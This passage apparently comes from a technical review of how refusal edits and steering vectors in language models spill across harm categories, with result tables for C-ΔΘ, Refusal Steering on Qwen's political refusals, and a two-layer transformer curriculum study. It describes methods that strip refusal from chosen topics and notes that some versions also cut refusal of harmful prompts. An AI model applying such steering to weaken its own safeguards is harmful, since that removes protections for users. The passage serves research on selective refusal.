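| Hate | 80 | 65.0% | 92.5% | **83.8%** | 91.2% | 86.2% | 93.8% |
| Health | 10 | 10.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% | **50.0%** | 50.0% | 70.0% |
| Legal | 20 | 30.0% | 95.0% | 55.0% | 70.0% | **75.0%** | 80.0% |
| Sexual | 40 | 70.0% | 90.0% | 92.5% | 95.0% | 90.0% | **97.5%** |

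(The hate, legal and sexual rows include some related topics. Their sizes are inferred from the steps between percentages, because the paper's lists of topics don't quite fit its figures.)

The edits were not confined to their categories. Refusal rose by an average of 32 points where the edit matched the prompts (the bold figures) and 34 points where it didn't. Only the edit for sexual content worked best on its own category. The hate edit raised refusal of hate prompts less than any of the other four edits did.

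The health row is the most striking, but it has only ten prompts. Gemma refused one of them before editing, six after the crime edit and five after the health edit. A one-prompt difference is too small to show that the crime edit affects health questions more than the health edit does. The crime row is much firmer evidence of spillover. Gemma refused 115 of 180 crime prompts before editing, 169 after the health edit and 167 after the crime edit.

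Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct shows the same pattern, though it refused more prompts to begin with. Refusal rose by an average of 23 points on the matching category and about 26 on the others.

Kasliwal and colleagues count these increases as robustness. SORRY-Bench's makers consider all of its prompts potentially unsafe, so for a general chatbot, an edit that carries over from crime to hate may be better than one that affects only crime. The edits also raised Gemma's refusal rate on WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreak prompts that disguise their requests, from 0% to between 33% and 89%.

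The operator of a medical information service may want the model to refuse help with crime but still answer questions about symptoms and doses. After the crime edit, the model refused five more of the ten health prompts, which this operator would consider spillover. C-ΔΘ distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones, but this table gives no evidence that it distinguishes between harm categories.

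One reason may be that the circuits for different categories overlap. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each category's circuit contains 25,395 of 126,976 channels. The average *Jaccard overlap* between two circuits, the number of channels they share divided by the number in at least one of them, is 0.571. Two circuits therefore typically share about 73% of their channels, whereas random selections of the same size would share 20%. As a result, an edit for crime changes many of the weights that an edit for health would.

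Developers can merge edits for several categories by averaging the changes to shared channels and halving the rest. On Gemma-3-4B-IT, merging the sexual and health edits cut refusal of harmless prompts from about 6% to 1.6%, but refusal of health prompts also fell, from 53.0% to 39.6%. The researchers tested merged models only on the categories they had merged, so these results don't measure spillover to other categories.

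A better matrix would take little work to produce, because the researchers already had 500 test prompts for each category and could run every edit on all five sets. Doing the same for CAST and unmasked editing would show whether any of the methods confines refusal to a category. The published results can't show this because only C-ΔΘ has figures across categories.

### Steering by topic and task

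The reverse problem is to remove refusal from one topic while the model keeps refusing everything else it refused before. *Refusal Steering* attempts this for Chinese politics. Alibaba's Qwen models usually either refuse questions on this subject or answer them with official talking points.

The method starts from 1,497 politically sensitive prompts and 3,712 others on subjects such as maths, code and everyday conversation. A plain difference of means would pick up any way in which the two groups differ. The researchers instead give less weight to directions in which the answered prompts already vary a lot:

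$$v \propto (\Sigma_N + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_P - \mu_N)$$

Here $\mu_P$ and $\mu_N$ are the mean hidden states of refused and answered prompts, $\Sigma_N$ is the covariance of the answered ones, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. If the difference of means is $(2, 2)$ and the answered prompts have uncorrelated entries with variances 4 and 1, the result is $(0.5, 2)$, ignoring $\lambda$, which puts most of the weight on the second entry. The best version also weights each prompt by how strongly the model refuses it.

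Steering away from this vector gave the following refusal rates on 340 political prompts and 100 harmful ones from JailbreakBench:

| Model | Political, before | Political, after | Harmful, before | Harmful, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next, 80 billion parameters | 92.4% | 23.8% | 99% | 99% |
| 4-billion reasoning model | 81.5% | 34.7% | 98% | 78% |
| 4-billion instruction model | 89.1% | 32.7% | 99% | 55% |

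The largest model lost most of its political refusals and none of its refusals of harmful prompts. This is the clearest case here of changing refusal on only one topic, although the model's score on a set of engineering questions also fell, from 76.9% to 67.7%. The researchers suggest that large models represent different kinds of refusal separately and small ones merge them. That is plausible, but size alone doesn't confine the change to one topic, since the seven other vectors they tried on the same 80-billion-parameter model cut refusal of harmful prompts to between 81% and 92%.

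Adding refusal was harder. Steering the large model towards the same vector raised refusal of prompts about world politics from 25% to nearly 50% with little effect on general prompts, but stronger steering began to increase refusal of general prompts too. The general prompts were 100 random conversations, so the test could have missed increased refusal on related topics such as history or law. The researchers suggest that a robust version might need a gate like CAST's.

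Steering can also be tailored to each task. When Maskey and colleagues adjusted Llama's hidden states separately for each task, they removed 1.57 points of wrongful refusal for each point of correct refusal lost, compared with 0.67 when they removed one global direction.

The task-specific method is therefore more than twice as selective by this measure, though the result comes from a single run. Using it also requires knowing which task each prompt belongs to. The researchers advise developers to use it only for harmless tasks they have defined in advance. This approach might work for a translation service but not for a general assistant.

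### Learning two tasks together or in turn

In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) tested whether the order of training affects whether a model keeps two kinds of behaviour apart or merges them. They used transformers with only two layers. Each prompt contains four five-symbol strings with their answers, then a fifth string without an answer. The answer is the string's first symbol in the copy-first task and its last symbol in the copy-last task. The model has to work out the task from the four examples.

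The researchers pretrained models in two ways. *Balanced* training used equal numbers of examples from both tasks throughout. *Imbalanced* training started with 90% copy-last examples and moved gradually to an equal mixture. They then trained each model to output a refusal token on one task, using data in which 10% of the examples were correctly answered examples of the other task.

Models from imbalanced pretraining learned the refusal with little spillover onto the task they were supposed to keep answering. Models from balanced pretraining wrongly refused many examples of that task early on. The paper plots these refusals as curves but gives no overall number. Accuracy on that task later recovered, so the spillover was partly temporary, at least when the training data included some answered examples.

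To see how each model solved the tasks, Bruijns and colleagues replaced the output of the second attention step with its average, which removes whatever it contributed about the particular prompt:

| Pretraining | Copy-first accuracy | Copy-last accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 51.9% | 42.9% |
| Imbalanced | 2.1% | 99.1% |

After balanced pretraining, both tasks depended on this step, and without it accuracy fell to about the level of guessing between the first and last symbols. After imbalanced pretraining, only copy-first depended on it.

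*Activation patching* gives more direct evidence. The researchers took a prompt for one task and changed the answers in its four examples to fit the other task, so that the model switched tasks. They then restored one internal signal at a time from the original run and measured how much of the original accuracy came back. The two most informative signals were the keys of the second attention step, which help determine where the model attends, and the input to the second MLP step:

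| Pretraining | Signal restored | Copy-first recovered | Copy-last recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Attention keys | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| Balanced | MLP input | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Imbalanced | Attention keys | 81.2% | 39.0% |
| Imbalanced | MLP input | 54.9% | 89.3% |

Balanced pretraining produced one pathway for both tasks, while imbalanced pretraining produced two overlapping pathways, with large differences between runs. Patching the models again after refusal training showed that the components that had solved a task also produced its refusals. Refusal training had reused the existing circuits, so refusal of one task could easily spread to another that shared its circuit.

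Hidden states showed the same contrast. Before refusal training, the cosine similarity between the two tasks' hidden states was close to 1 after balanced pretraining and near 0 after imbalanced pretraining. This fits the idea behind DCR, but the pretraining order also changed the circuits, so the experiment can't show that separating the hidden states alone would have been enough. Across many training settings, models with more specialised circuits tended to have less spillover, including a few that had specialised after balanced pretraining. This correlation supports the broader explanation.

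The comparison has a selection problem because it includes only models that learned both tasks. All 100 models with imbalanced pretraining did, but only 22 of the 100 with balanced pretraining did, and those 22 may be unusual in other ways.

The tasks are also far simpler than harm categories. They conflict on almost every prompt, and refusal is a single token. A language model learns about crime, medicine and law from the same body of text, often from the same document, so a developer couldn't easily teach it one subject at a time. Bruijns and colleagues say it isn't yet clear how far the effect extends to larger models. Their experiment is better evidence about why spillover happens than about how to prevent it.

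### A contrastive loss between categories

None of the work in this section uses a contrastive loss to separate one harm category from another. The published test results for DCR and GOAL also don't include refusal rates by harm category before and after training.

DCR might make category spillover worse if used unchanged. Its loss pulls the hidden states of harmful prompts together, whether the prompts concern crime or health. If prompts with similar hidden states have more strongly coupled gradients, refusal training on crime would affect health prompts more than it would without DCR.

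A version for categories would need different pairs. Crime prompts could form positive pairs with each other and negative pairs with health, legal and borderline prompts. The other categories shouldn't form positive pairs among themselves, because the model may need to answer one and refuse another. A retain loss like X-Boundary's could instead keep their representations from shifting. Models already separate categories more distinctly in how they represent harmfulness than in how they represent refusal, and a loss could build on that separation. The natural test is a matrix like the one for C-ΔΘ, with hundreds of prompts in every row and each method tuned to the same refusal rate on its target category.
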